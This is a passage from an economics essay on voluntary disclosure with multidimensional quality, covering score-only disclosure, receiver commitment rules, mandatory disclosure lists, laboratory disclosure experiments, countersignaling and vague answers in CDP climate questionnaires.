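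If lovers are spread evenly along the line instead, A earns only 0.44 from silence and prefers to prove its high quality. Hotz and Xiao measure how closely taste and location go together on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, A switches to silence once this measure reaches about 0.57, and they prove that such a cutoff always exists. They also note that the equilibrium is not unique, since a high-quality A discloses if buyers assume that a silent firm has low quality.

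No buyer here prefers low quality, so the first condition for separate unraveling holds. The second fails because a firm that gains from higher perceived quality also loses from tougher competition. A mandate would lower prices, which gives firms a reason to oppose it even when their products are good.

### Revealing only the average

A sender can also reveal a total and hide how it is made up. *Score Disclosure* (Drugov and Celik, 2021) considers a monopolist whose product has two qualities, q₁ and q₂, that all buyers value. A buyer values the product at θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂, where the tastes θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The firm knows the distribution of tastes but not any individual buyer's tastes. It can make any true statement about the qualities, and production is free.

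When all tastes from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a balanced product (0.5, 0.5) earns more than a lopsided product (1, 0). Buyers value the lopsided product at θ₁ and the balanced one at the average of θ₁ and θ₂. Both valuations average 0.5, but very low and very high valuations are rarer for the balanced product because a buyer's two tastes partly offset each other. The firm's best price for either product is at or below 0.5, and at those prices at least as many buyers take the balanced product. At a price of 0.4, for example, 68 per cent of buyers take the balanced product and 60 per cent take the lopsided one.

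Buyers who know only the average of a product's two qualities expect each to equal that average, so a product with unequal qualities sells as if they were equal.

| Qualities | Average | Profit if buyers know both qualities | Profit if buyers know only the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.272 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.204 | 0.218 |
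| (0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.218 |

Drugov and Celik prove that an equilibrium exists in which the firm discloses only this average, which they call the score. A vague message cannot make the score look higher, because buyers assume the lowest average it allows. The firm does not want to reveal more than the score, because buyers who see only the score average over all firms that share it and so expect a balanced product, which is the most profitable belief for that score.

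Before the firm knows its qualities, it expects the same profit from complete silence as from disclosing the score, but complete silence is not an equilibrium. If all qualities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a silent firm earns 0.272, while a firm with an average of 0.6 could earn 0.327 by proving it, so the average unravels.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if buyers assume that a firm that announces only its score has the most lopsided product with that score. If a firm with qualities (0.6, 0.2) announced only its score of 0.4, buyers would believe its qualities were (0.8, 0), and it would earn 0.200 instead of the 0.204 it earns by disclosing both. Every type earns at least as much in the score equilibrium as under full disclosure, and every lopsided type earns more.

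Drugov and Celik add that the score equilibrium "defeats" full disclosure, using a test that Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proposed in 1993. One equilibrium defeats another if there is a message that:

- no type sends in the second equilibrium;
- some group of types sends in the first, where each member does at least as well as in the second and at least one does better;
- the receiver, in the second equilibrium, would not attribute to that group.

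The message "my average is 0.5" meets all three conditions. No firm sends it under full disclosure, and every firm that sends it in the score equilibrium earns at least as much as it would under full disclosure. Buyers who attribute it to the most lopsided product are therefore wrong about who would send it. If they attributed it to all firms with that average, the firm with (1, 0) would stop disclosing its qualities. No other equilibrium defeats the score equilibrium. In a later version of his paper, Celik (2012) shows that the equilibrium in which sellers reveal either the feature or its distance from the middle is the only undefeated one in his model.

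Like Gieczewski and Titova's test for joint announcements, this one checks whether buyers' skepticism is reasonable given who gains from a message, but it also requires the message to already have its meaning in another equilibrium. The test counts only the senders' gains, so buyers may end up better or worse off. For (1, 0), the score lowers the price from 0.5 to 0.41 and raises buyers' average gain from 0.125 to 0.137. For (0.6, 0.4), it raises the price slightly and gives buyers less information, so they are worse off.

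An overall score also lets risk-averse applicants A and B insure each other without including Z, who cannot prove an average of 0.5. Any applicant who values a payment at its square root and faces the same two kinds of employer does at least as well by announcing her average as by revealing both scores.

### What the average leaves out

A receiver who puts a weight of ω on the first attribute and 1 − ω on the second values a type at

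(q₁ + q₂)/2 + (ω − ½)(q₁ − q₂)

The score reveals the first term and nothing about the difference in the second. An employer with equal weights multiplies this difference by zero, so it needs only the score. An employer that wants only technical skill multiplies the difference by ½. That employer would value A at 1 and B at 0 if it knew their skills, but it values them equally because it sees only that both have a score of 0.5.

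The score can also lead a specialised employer to hire the wrong applicant. C scores 0.6 overall and A scores 0.5. An employer that wants only technical skill would hire C, because an applicant with an overall score of 0.5 is equally likely to be A or B and so has an expected technical score of 0.5. But A is worth 1 to this employer, and C is worth only 0.6.

An index that used one employer's weights would solve the problem for that employer, but not for employers with different weights. Two indices with different weights would reveal each applicant's exact type. For example, if the average is 0.5 and an index with weights 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.8, the type must be (1, 0). The applicants would then lose their insurance, so they have no reason to publish the second index.

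### What the results assume about prices

In the models of Sun, Celik, and Drugov and Celik, the seller does not know buyers' tastes and charges a single price that they see before they decide. If he knew each buyer's taste and could charge each a separate price, silence would lose its advantage. In Sun's example with a quality of 1 and a feature of 0, he would earn 0.5 whether he disclosed or stayed silent, and at lower qualities he would earn more by disclosing. Drugov and Celik also find that a firm that knows the buyer's tastes can do equally well with full disclosure or with an index that uses the buyer's own weights.

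The score result also depends on low production costs. When costs are high, the firm charges more than the average buyer would pay and sells only to enthusiasts, and a lopsided product attracts more of them. If production costs 0.5 per unit, the lopsided product (1, 0) earns 0.063 and the balanced product (0.5, 0.5) earns 0.037. With evenly distributed tastes, the lopsided product is more profitable once the cost exceeds about 0.14.

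When someone else fixes the price, the firm prefers to reveal only its score if the price is below the score, and both qualities if the price is above it. The price acts like the employer's bar, since A and B preferred silence only when the bar was low. Drugov and Celik suggest that universities with low regulated tuition will therefore tend to publish average ratings.

Koessler and Skreta, in *Informed seller with taste heterogeneity*, drop the posted price and let the seller choose any selling procedure once he knows his product. The model generally has a continuous range of equilibria with different revenues, and one of them achieves the highest revenue the seller could expect before learning his type. In that equilibrium, the seller generally benefits from his private information and gains nothing from committing in advance to a disclosure rule.

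## What a receiver can do to get full disclosure

A and B pool because they do not know which skill the employer wants. If, before applicants decide what to disclose, the employer announces how much weight it gives each skill, the pool unravels whatever A's and B's attitudes to risk.

| Announced weights (technical, clients) | A | B | C | Z | Types that may stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
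| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | B and Z |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | A and Z |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Z |

If only technical skill counts, A and C disclose. The employer cannot tell B from Z but loses nothing, because both are worth 0 to it. If the average counts, A and B leave any pool that contains Z. A and B can still pool without Z, but 0.5 is then the right payment for each.

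An employer has no reason to misstate its weights, because announcing the true ones already leads applicants to disclose everything it needs to know. Not every employer has to make an announcement. If there are only two kinds of employer and those that want technical skill say so, applicants can infer that an employer that says nothing wants skill with clients.

The applicants who pooled lose when employers announce their weights. With square-root payoffs and four equally common types, A, B and Z each got 0.577 by staying silent. After the announcement, A and B each get 1 from one kind of employer and 0 from the other, an average of 0.5, and Z gets 0.

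### When applicants train for the weights

Applicants who learn the weights early enough may improve only the skills that count. Suppose an employer needs both skills but puts all the weight on technical skill because it is easier to test. An applicant with time to improve only one skill will choose the technical one, and the employer will end up with more people like A than it wants.

The problem in this example is that the weights differ from the employer's real needs. If the weights are accurate, an extra point of skill earns the applicant exactly what it is worth to the employer. The objection still applies to skills that nobody can prove, since a weight on them cannot reward anyone, but keeping the weights secret does not make those skills easier to prove.

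Secret weights do encourage a risk-averse applicant who expects to disclose to be balanced, because scores of (0.5, 0.5) are worth 0.707 to her and (1, 0) only 0.5. But secrecy also helps keep the pool together, and applicants in the pool gain nothing from improving. While A and B pool without Z, silence is worth 0.707 to A whatever her skill with clients. Disclosure becomes better for her only when her client score reaches about 0.17, so a smaller improvement doesn't benefit her. An employer can avoid much of this problem by announcing its weights after applicants have trained and before they apply, at least until applicants learn to predict them.

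An employer that can test only one skill can also avoid revealing which one it will test. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a receiver who must decide whether to grant a request that depends on two facts but can check at most one of them. Unlike the senders discussed so far, this sender can also make false claims. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, explain why it often helps the receiver to choose the check at random. If the sender knew which fact the receiver would check, she could lie about the other. If an applicant like A claims to be good at both skills, she has an even chance of failing a random test, so she has a reason to be truthful about both and to work on both.

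### Grading the decision

Announced weights may not break a pool if the employer only hires or rejects, since A loses nothing by staying silent with B when the hiring threshold is low. If the wage, hours or seniority of the post instead rises with the score the employer expects, A gains by disclosing and separating herself from B.

Uncertainty about the bar has a similar effect. Suppose applicants know that the employer wants technical skill and think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55. A has a 75 per cent chance of the job if she pools with B, and is certain of it if she proves her score. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) uses the same idea in a general model where the receiver has a finite number of responses. In one illustration, a prosecutor who does not know how lenient the jury is strictly prefers to present all the evidence that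 points to guilt, because each piece raises the chance of a conviction. The same uncertainty makes a sender strictly prefer to hide bad evidence that she might otherwise have disclosed out of indifference.

Grading works only if the receiver also announces the weights. The payments in the running example are already graded, but A and B still pool because they are risk-averse. If applicants are unsure of both the weights and the bar, A still has a 75 per cent chance by staying silent and only a 50 per cent chance by disclosing.

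Grading also has a drawback when the decision is yes or no. Suppose A, B and C are equally common, the employer has announced that it wants technical skill, and its gain from a hire is the score minus 0.45. If everyone stays silent, it hires everyone and gains 0.083 per applicant. If it instead hires applicants with a probability equal to their expected score, A and C disclose and the gain rises to 0.213. This is still below the 0.233 it would gain if it knew every score and hired only those worth hiring, because it turns C away 40% of the time. It also has to keep to the lottery after seeing C's score, even though it would then prefer to hire her outright.

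### Scoring a missing attribute at its lowest value

An employer can keep its weights private and still announce that it will score every missing attribute at 0. A silent applicant then counts as (0, 0) and gets nothing from either kind of employer, so A, B and C all disclose. A can leave out her skill with clients, but the employer then scores her as (1, 0), which is her true score. C loses if she leaves out either score.

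If type Z exists, this scoring is the same as skeptical inference. If it does not, the employer is treating a silent applicant as a type nobody has, whereas a skeptical receiver can attribute silence only to a type that exists, here A, B or C. Each of these types has scores that add up to at least 1, so whatever employers believe about a silent applicant, at least one kind of employer would want to pay her 0.5 or more. For both kinds to pay her 0, employers therefore have to commit to the rule in advance.

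As long as every applicant can disclose, the rule does no harm, because nobody stays silent and the employer never has to apply it. It also prevents a pool of silent applicants from forming, even if employers are unsure which kind of specialist a silent applicant is.

### When commitment adds nothing

Economists have often found that a receiver gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) gives the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove good news and are worth 90, and a quarter can prove bad news and are worth 30. Professors with bad news hide it, so the dean pays 90 to professors who show good news and 50 to those who stay silent, which is the silent group's average value.

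The dean cannot do better by fixing a salary scale in advance. To make professors with bad news reveal it, he would have to pay them at least as much as those who stay silent, although they are worth less. He does better to pay both groups 50, as he would without a scale. Hart and colleagues prove that, in general, the best rule fixed in advance has the same outcome as the equilibrium that the truth-leaning test selects if the response is a single number, every type wants it to be higher, every type can reveal everything it knows, and the receiver always does better the closer the response is to one ideal level.

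Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to silence in the United States, where judges and juries may not hold a defendant's refusal to give information against him. This rule is also a commitment, but it forbids skeptical inference, and they argue that the best rule would not include such a ban.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions with a finite number of types, even when the sender cannot present all her evidence. In one of their examples, which has a continuous range of types, a sender has two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and can show only one. The receiver wants to accept her if the scores add up to at least 1. If it accepts anyone who shows a score above 1/2, it makes a mistake in a quarter of cases. The best rule is to require at least 2/3, which reduces mistakes to a sixth of cases. The receiver would follow this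 rule even without commitment, because if senders show their better score, one who shows exactly 2/3 has an even chance of a total of at least 1. The rule favours specialists. A and B pass with a score of 1, while C fails with 0.6, although her total of 1.2 is higher than theirs.

Commitment can help under other conditions. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, describe a receiver who must name the sender's type, a number from 1 to 1,000, and gains only by naming it exactly. The sender wants the receiver to name as high a number as possible. Type 1,000 is twice as common as any other type but cannot prove anything, while every other type can prove its number. Without commitment, the receiver's best guess after silence is 1,000, so everyone stays silent and the receiver is right 2 times in 1,001. If the receiver commits to answering silence with 0, every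 type except 1,000 discloses and the receiver is right 999 times in 1,001.

If the receiver's loss is instead the squared error, committing to a rule does not reduce it. Types 1 to 61 then stay silent along with type 1,000, and the receiver responds to silence with an estimate of about 62. The benefit of more disclosure would not make up for misjudging type 1,000 by almost 1,000 points.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also show that commitment has no value if there is a best rule under which, whenever the sender has several equally good replies, the receiver does equally well with each. This result uses Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy. An employer's threat to pay a silent applicant nothing can be part of a Nash equilibrium if nobody is silent, since the employer never has to carry it out. The equilibria in the earlier sections also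 require a sensible response to unexpected messages. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2023) extends the result to equilibria of that kind under stronger assumptions about the receiver's preferences, which always hold if there are only two outcomes.

### Commitment when the weights are unknown

The theorems for single-number responses do not cover an applicant who is unsure of the weights. Her message leads to one payment from technical employers and another from client employers, so there is no single number that every type wants to raise. If A and B disclose, they do not gain equally from raising either payment. When the two kinds of employer make yes-or-no decisions, there are also four combined outcomes instead of two.

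A small change to the running example shows that commitment can then be valuable. Suppose A and B are the only types, equally common, and one applicant in ten has lost her certificates and cannot prove anything. Each employer's loss is the squared difference between its payment and the score it cares about. Since some silent applicants are A and some are B, no employer can be certain of a silent applicant's type. With square-root payoffs, any such doubt makes silence worth more than 0.5, so everyone who could disclose stays silent too. In the only equilibrium, both kinds of employer pay everyone 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.25.

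If employers commit to paying nothing to applicants who stay silent, the nine in ten who can disclose do so, and the average error falls to 0.05. This is harsh on applicants who have lost their certificates, and employers do better by paying something for silence. Any payment below 0.25 still leads everyone who can disclose to do so, and a payment just under 0.25 lowers the average error to about 0.03.

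The gain depends on risk aversion. Risk-neutral applicants would be indifferent between silence and disclosure at a payment of 0.5, so a slight preference for telling the truth would be enough to make them disclose.

Employers may disagree about who should commit. If only technical employers refuse to pay silent applicants, A and B can expect about 0.35 from staying silent, so both disclose. Client employers then learn the same facts and can still pay silent applicants 0.5. Their average error is 0.025, compared with 0.05 for technical employers, so each kind would rather the other committed.

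A receiver might also make silence look worse by making evidence easier to obtain. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, studies senders who may hold many kinds of evidence and a receiver who responds with a single number. He proves that, in the receiver's best equilibrium, a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favourably to every message. In the dean's case, if only 20 per cent of professors lack evidence, and good and bad news are equally common among the rest, the pay for silence falls from 50 to 40. But when A and B are unsure of the weights, both types still stay silent, even if only one applicant in a hundred has lost her certificates. Employers still cannot be certain about a silent applicant.

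### Requiring a fixed list

A mandatory list of disclosures removes the choice to be silent. A, B, C and Z all reveal themselves if the law requires applicants to report both scores, whatever they believe about the weights, the bar or the risk. Reporting laws for AI developers are such lists.

The list can sometimes leave out one attribute. Suppose it covers only the technical score. A and C then reveal their types, because no other type scores 1 or 0.6. B and Z both report a technical score of 0, but B can now prove her skill with clients and gain with every employer that wants it. As with an applicant who has already proved one score, disclosure of a single missing attribute unravels if no receiver prefers less of it and responses are graded. If two attributes are missing, types can again be unranked. For example, if there are three specialists and the list covers only engineering, the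 designer and the manager can still pool.

A list can also achieve what a receiver's commitment cannot. Jiang describes an aircraft manufacturer that wants the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve a design. Half of designs are bad, and the manufacturer has evidence of the fault for two-thirds of the bad ones. The FAA gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it approves only if the chance that the design is good is at least 2/3. If it approved every design submitted without evidence of a fault, manufacturers would hide such evidence, and the chance would be only 1/2. The FAA therefore rejects every design in every equilibrium. Committing to approve silent manufacturers would not help, because those with evidence of faults would stay silent too.

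If manufacturers must report bad evidence, a design with no bad evidence has a 3/4 chance of being good, and the FAA approves it. The share of designs that win approval rises from 0 to 2/3, and the FAA's average gain rises from 0 to 1/6. Both sides do better, although manufacturers with bad evidence would not report it voluntarily.

The gain disappears if manufacturers can skip their test flights, because a manufacturer that skips them has nothing to report and looks the same as one whose tests found no fault. If all of them skip the tests, the chance that a design is good falls back to 1/2 and the FAA rejects every design again. The list must therefore require the tests as well as the results, which makes manufacturers with good designs pay for tests too.

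A list has other drawbacks. It removes the insurance A and B gave each other, and it can hurt the receivers it is meant to help, as when Sun's seller raises his price once he has to reveal a feature. Like announced weights, it encourages senders to work on what they must report. A list written into law is also slower to change than an employer's weights.

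## What experiments and markets show

Whether a sender discloses depends on how she expects receivers to interpret silence. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments, where they can see what each sender hides. Most of these experiments use a single attribute.

In the game used in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender sees a secret number and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is. In theory, only a sender with the lowest number has no reason to show it. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about hidden numbers and guessed too high. Senders predicted the guesses accurately on average, so hiding low numbers was a sensible response.

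Experience narrows the gap between theory and practice. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) presents an experiment that builds on one by Jin and colleagues. It reports that disclosure in the earlier experiment rose over time when players learned the result of each round, and came close to full disclosure when they also swapped roles. It also cites a study of the streetcar industry in the 1890s, in which companies disclosed more as they learned.

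Benndorf, Kübler and Normann note that unraveling is generally incomplete in laboratory disclosure games. Naive receivers are not the only cause. In an earlier experiment of theirs, a computer played the receiver, and low-productivity senders still disclosed too rarely. Receivers' motives can matter as well as their reasoning. Hagenbach and Saucet find that receivers are less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion would threaten their self-image.

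People also misread silence in real markets. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, whose experiment appears below, cite a study of films that studios released without showing them to critics first. Audiences misjudged how good these films were on average.

### One number against two

Farina and Leccese asked whether a second attribute would make receivers more skeptical. A receiver who sees one number and a blank beside it might realize that the sender left the blank for a reason. If senders expected this, they would disclose more.

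In 2022, researchers recruited 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half played a one-number game and half a two-number game. Each student was either a sender or a receiver for all 50 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round and no feedback until the end.

In the one-number game, the secret number was equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The sender showed it or sent no message, and the receiver guessed a whole number from 1 to 5. If the number was θ and the guess was a, the payoffs in points were

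sender: 110 − 20(5 − a)^1.4

receiver: 110 − 20|θ − a|^1.4

The sender got −29, 17, 57, 90 or 110 points for a guess of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. Two hundred points were worth a dollar.

In the two-number game, the computer drew two such numbers independently. The sender could show both, either one or neither, and the receiver guessed both. The computer then picked one of the numbers at random, and each player's pay depended on that number and the receiver's guess for it.

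After each of the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also asked players about their beliefs. Players saw the message of another randomly chosen sender. Receivers gave a probability for each possible secret number, and senders gave a probability for each possible guess. More accurate answers raised the chance of winning a 100-point prize. Using another sender's message stopped senders from choosing a message just to make these questions easier.

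In theory, the second number cannot increase disclosure and may reduce it. Full disclosure is an equilibrium in both games, because receivers can guess 1 for any missing number. But the two-number game has another equilibrium in which senders with (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 1) all stay silent. Their numbers average 1.67 and guesses must be whole numbers, so the receiver's best guess for each is 2. A sender with (1, 3) then gets 17 points from staying silent. If she shows both numbers, she gets −29 or 57, which averages 14. A sender with (1, 4) would average 30.5 by showing both, so she discloses.

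A sender with (2, 2) gets 17 whether she discloses or stays silent, and the equilibrium holds only if she stays silent at least 35 per cent of the time. If receivers could guess fractions, their guess would fall below 2, she would disclose, and the rest of the pool would unravel. The one-number game has a similar equilibrium in which senders with 1 and 2 stay silent, but it breaks down if those with a 2 disclose even occasionally.

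The sender with (1, 3) has the same insurance motive as A and B, but a weaker one. She does not know which number will count, and each increase in the guess adds less to her payoff than the one before, so she prefers a certain guess of 2 to an even chance of 1 or 3.

Senders in fact disclosed more in the two-number game, as the table shows.

| Secret number | Shown in the one-number game | Shown in the two-number game |
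|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| All | 57.2% | 65.0% |

The combined rate for 1 and 2 rose from 16.5 to 33.4 per cent. The increase for 2 is statistically strong, while the increase for 1 is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The rates for 3, 4 and 5 did not change significantly.

Senders in the two-number game showed both numbers in 47 per cent of rounds, one number in 37 per cent and neither in 17 per cent. When they showed only one, it was at least as high as the hidden one 87 per cent of the time. Of the senders with a 1 and a 5, 77 per cent showed only the 5. This behaviour departs from the pooling equilibrium, in which senders with a 1 and a 3 would hide both numbers. Only 25 per cent of those senders did so, and 54 per cent showed only the 3.

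Receivers were not more skeptical in the two-number game. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.25 in the one-number game and 2.58 in the two-number game. Farina and Leccese describe these guesses as close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers. Hidden numbers averaged about 1.8 and 1.9 respectively, so receivers guessed too high in both games, especially in the two-number game. They also guessed about the same whether the sender had hidden one number or both. After seeing one number, they still thought there was a fair chance that the hidden one was higher.

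The change came from what senders expected. On average, they expected a guess of 1.98 after silence in the one-number game and 1.97 after complete silence in the two-number game, but only 1.75 for a number hidden beside a shown one. A sender who expects a guess of about 2 gains almost nothing by showing a 2, but one who expects 1.75 does gain. Disclosure of 2s rose most. Because receivers guessed higher than senders expected, senders disclosed more low numbers than was in their own interest.

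An earlier experiment by Sheth supports this explanation. Two competing senders each had one number, so receivers could compare disclosure decisions made by different people. Competition reduced concealment, but senders did not expect receivers to become more skeptical. Farina and Leccese note that a withheld number beside a disclosed one reveals more about a sender's motives when the same person made both decisions.

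The experiment does not test what happens when types have no ranking that receivers can use. Everyone knew that each number was equally likely to count, and no receiver had private tastes. The type (1, 1) was the worst on both numbers, so a receiver could always assume 1 for a blank. The two-number game added both a second attribute and uncertainty about which attribute would count, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The result may also depend on inexperience, since nobody received feedback, and only 30 students played the sender in each game.

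### Senders who want to be taken for each other

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, tested whether cycles of masquerade reduce disclosure. They ran 21 sessions with 354 people, mostly science students at two French engineering schools, who played 3,690 games. In each game, the sender sees two cards and is equally likely to be one of three types, with two yellow cards, two blue cards or one of each. The sender can show both cards, one or none. The receiver then chooses one of three actions, each of which is right for one type, and gets 3 points for the right action and 0 otherwise.

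The sender also got 3 or 0, but the actions that paid her 3 changed from session to session. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet used this variation to create 11 patterns of masquerade, some with cycles and some without. Players learned the sender's cards and both payoffs after every round.

Senders who did not want to masquerade as another type showed both cards about 95 per cent of the time. The next table compares the other senders and their receivers in games with and without a cycle.

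| | No cycle | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who want to masquerade and show both cards | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Receivers who choose the right action, all messages | 80% | 62% |
| Receivers who choose the right action after seeing one card | 76% | 54% |
| Receivers who choose the right action after silence | 58% | 44% |

Cycles made almost no difference to how often senders with a reason to hide disclosed everything. Full disclosure was less common overall in games with a cycle, but only 25 per cent of senders in those games had nothing to hide, compared with 44 per cent in games without one.

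Receivers learned less in cyclic games. After silence, they did only somewhat better than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing, and after seeing one card they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two types still possible. They also took longer to respond to vague messages in these games.

Part of the difference in receivers' accuracy between acyclic and cyclic games reflects how many types of sender wanted to be mistaken for another type. In acyclic games with one such type, receivers were right 96 per cent of the time. In acyclic games with two, they were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in one cyclic game that also had two. In that cyclic game, a sender with two yellow cards wanted the receiver to think she had two blue ones, and vice versa, while a sender with one of each wanted the receiver to know it. In the other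 cyclic games, receivers were right less than 60 per cent of the time.

This cyclic game has a full-disclosure equilibrium. The two types who want to be mistaken for each other do not want to be mistaken for the mixed type, so the receiver can deter silence by assuming that a silent sender has one card of each colour. In the experiment, receivers chose the action for the mixed type after only 8 per cent of silent messages. This is understandable, because the mixed type gets 3 points by showing both cards and so has no reason to be silent. Otherwise, receivers guessed one of the other two types and were right about half the time.

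A full-disclosure equilibrium may exist because receivers could hold a belief about silent senders that deters silence. But receivers may not hold that belief if it attributes silence to a type that would never be silent. The card game is direct evidence that people reject such beliefs.

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet explain the choices with a few steps of reasoning, none of which requires players to calculate probabilities:

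- Receivers ignore types that the evidence rules out.
- Senders who want to be recognized show both cards, and the rest send a vague message that could lead the receiver to an action they like.
- Receivers do not attribute a vague message to a type that would have shown both cards.
- Senders avoid vague messages that can no longer help them.

About 97 per cent of receivers' choices and 86 per cent of senders' choices fit this account. The last step was much harder than the others, and a third of the senders who could get it wrong did so.

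The payoffs limit what the experiment can show about disclosure. A sender who wants to masquerade gets 0, the lowest payoff in the game, if the receiver identifies her, so she risks nothing by being vague even with a perfectly skeptical receiver. Applicant A, by contrast, can expect 0.5 from disclosure and gives that up if she stays silent. Senders who wanted to masquerade also rarely showed both cards in acyclic games, which is unsurprising because in a full-disclosure equilibrium the receiver can work out their type from a vaguer message.

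### Silence as a sign of confidence

Even with one attribute, the best senders may stay silent if receivers already know something about them, which economists call countersignaling. Harbaugh and To (2017) point out in *False Modesty* that a sender who hurries to prove her quality may seem to fear that the receiver thinks poorly of her. For example, many restaurants with an A grade for hygiene do not post it.

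In their model, a sender's quality q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she wants the receiver's estimate of it to be as high as possible. She cannot prove q exactly, but if q is at least some standard s, she can prove that at no cost. The receiver also has a private impression of her, good or bad, which is more likely to be good when q is higher. For example, a diner may have heard about a restaurant from friends.

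Suppose first that the probability of a good impression is q, and that nobody discloses. A receiver with a good impression then estimates the quality at 2/3, and one with a bad impression at 1/3, so a silent sender can expect

⅔q + ⅓(1 − q) = ⅓ + ⅓q

Suppose a sender unexpectedly proves that she meets the standard, and the receiver assumes she only just does. She then gets s. If s is below 1/2, every type that could disclose does better by staying silent. With s = 0.4, silence is worth 0.47 to a sender who just meets the standard and 0.67 to the best sender. The weakest qualified sender loses least by disclosing, so the receiver can reasonably be skeptical of an unexpected disclosure and suspect that it comes from her.

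There can also be an equilibrium in which only middling senders disclose. Suppose the probability of a good impression is q³, so that only very good senders usually make one, and s is still 0.4. In one equilibrium, senders between 0.4 and 0.87 disclose. Those above 0.87 stay silent, as do those below 0.4, who have nothing to disclose. The table gives the estimate each type can expect.

| Quality | Chance of a good impression | Expected estimate after disclosure | Expected estimate after silence |
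|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.87 | 66% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.90 |

A silent sender is either very good or fairly bad, and a receiver with a good impression of her concludes that she is probably very good. The best senders can rely on making a good impression, so they can stay silent to set themselves apart from middling senders. Middling senders disclose because they might make a bad impression and, if silent, be taken for bad senders.

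Full disclosure also remains an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the standard is high enough. When the probability of a good impression is q, this happens once s exceeds 1/2, because even a receiver who assumes the worst about a disclosing sender then thinks well of her. Having several grades can also make full disclosure the only equilibrium. If senders can prove that they are above 0.4 or above 0.6, everyone above 0.6 proves it. A silent sender must then be below 0.6, and in that group proof of being above 0.4 is good news, so senders between 0.4 and 0.6 disclose too. Lower expectations also favour disclosure, since an easy standard impresses receivers who expect little.

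Harbaugh and To counted how often full-time faculty with doctorates used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in 26 economics departments in one US state. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 used a title in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. On course syllabi, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. These differences fit the theory, since faculty at the more prestigious universities have less to prove. But local custom could produce the same counts, and students at a university with a doctoral programme may assume that their teachers have doctorates. Harbaugh and To note that customs differ between countries, since professionals in Germany traditionally use full titles while those in England are more understated.

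### Business schools and restaurants

In Bond and Zeng's theory, firms at both extremes stay silent because they do not know what investors want. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they cite two field studies that they think support this theory. But countersignaling can produce the same pattern as silence from risk aversion.

Luca and Smith's 2015 study of business schools found that top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while others with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. The researchers present this as evidence of signaling and countersignaling.

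Countersignaling explains both the school and the restaurant cases better than Bond and Zeng's insurance does. Insurance requires some receivers to prefer the opposite extreme, and it is hard to think of a student who prefers a school because it ranks lower, or a diner who prefers a dirty kitchen. A top-ranked school therefore has no such preference to insure against. It can also expect many applicants to know its reputation already, as Harbaugh and To's countersignaling explanation requires.

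Senders at the top and bottom may also be silent for unrelated reasons. A restaurant with a poor rating may hope that diners will not notice the missing grade, as receivers in the laboratory were often not skeptical enough. A famous restaurant may not need the grade. Together, these two motives would produce silence at both extremes even if no sender were uncertain about tastes.

### Climate questionnaires

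*If Not Certain Be Vague* is a closer test, because investors do disagree about how much a firm should spend on the climate. It uses questionnaires that firms answer for CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which holds the world's largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. It measures silence by counting "non-answers", the questions that a firm leaves blank or answers vaguely. A word list and a language model trained on climate disclosures identify the vague answers.

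The study measures a firm's uncertainty about its investors by the share of the firm held by institutional investors who have not signed CDP's public request for climate information. Signing makes an investor's interest clear, so firms have to guess only about those who have not signed. Firms with a larger share of non-signers gave more non-answers. Firms with very good or very bad environmental performance were more likely to respond to uncertainty in this way. Firms also gave vaguer answers in countries where the public disagreed more about companies' responsibility for climate change.

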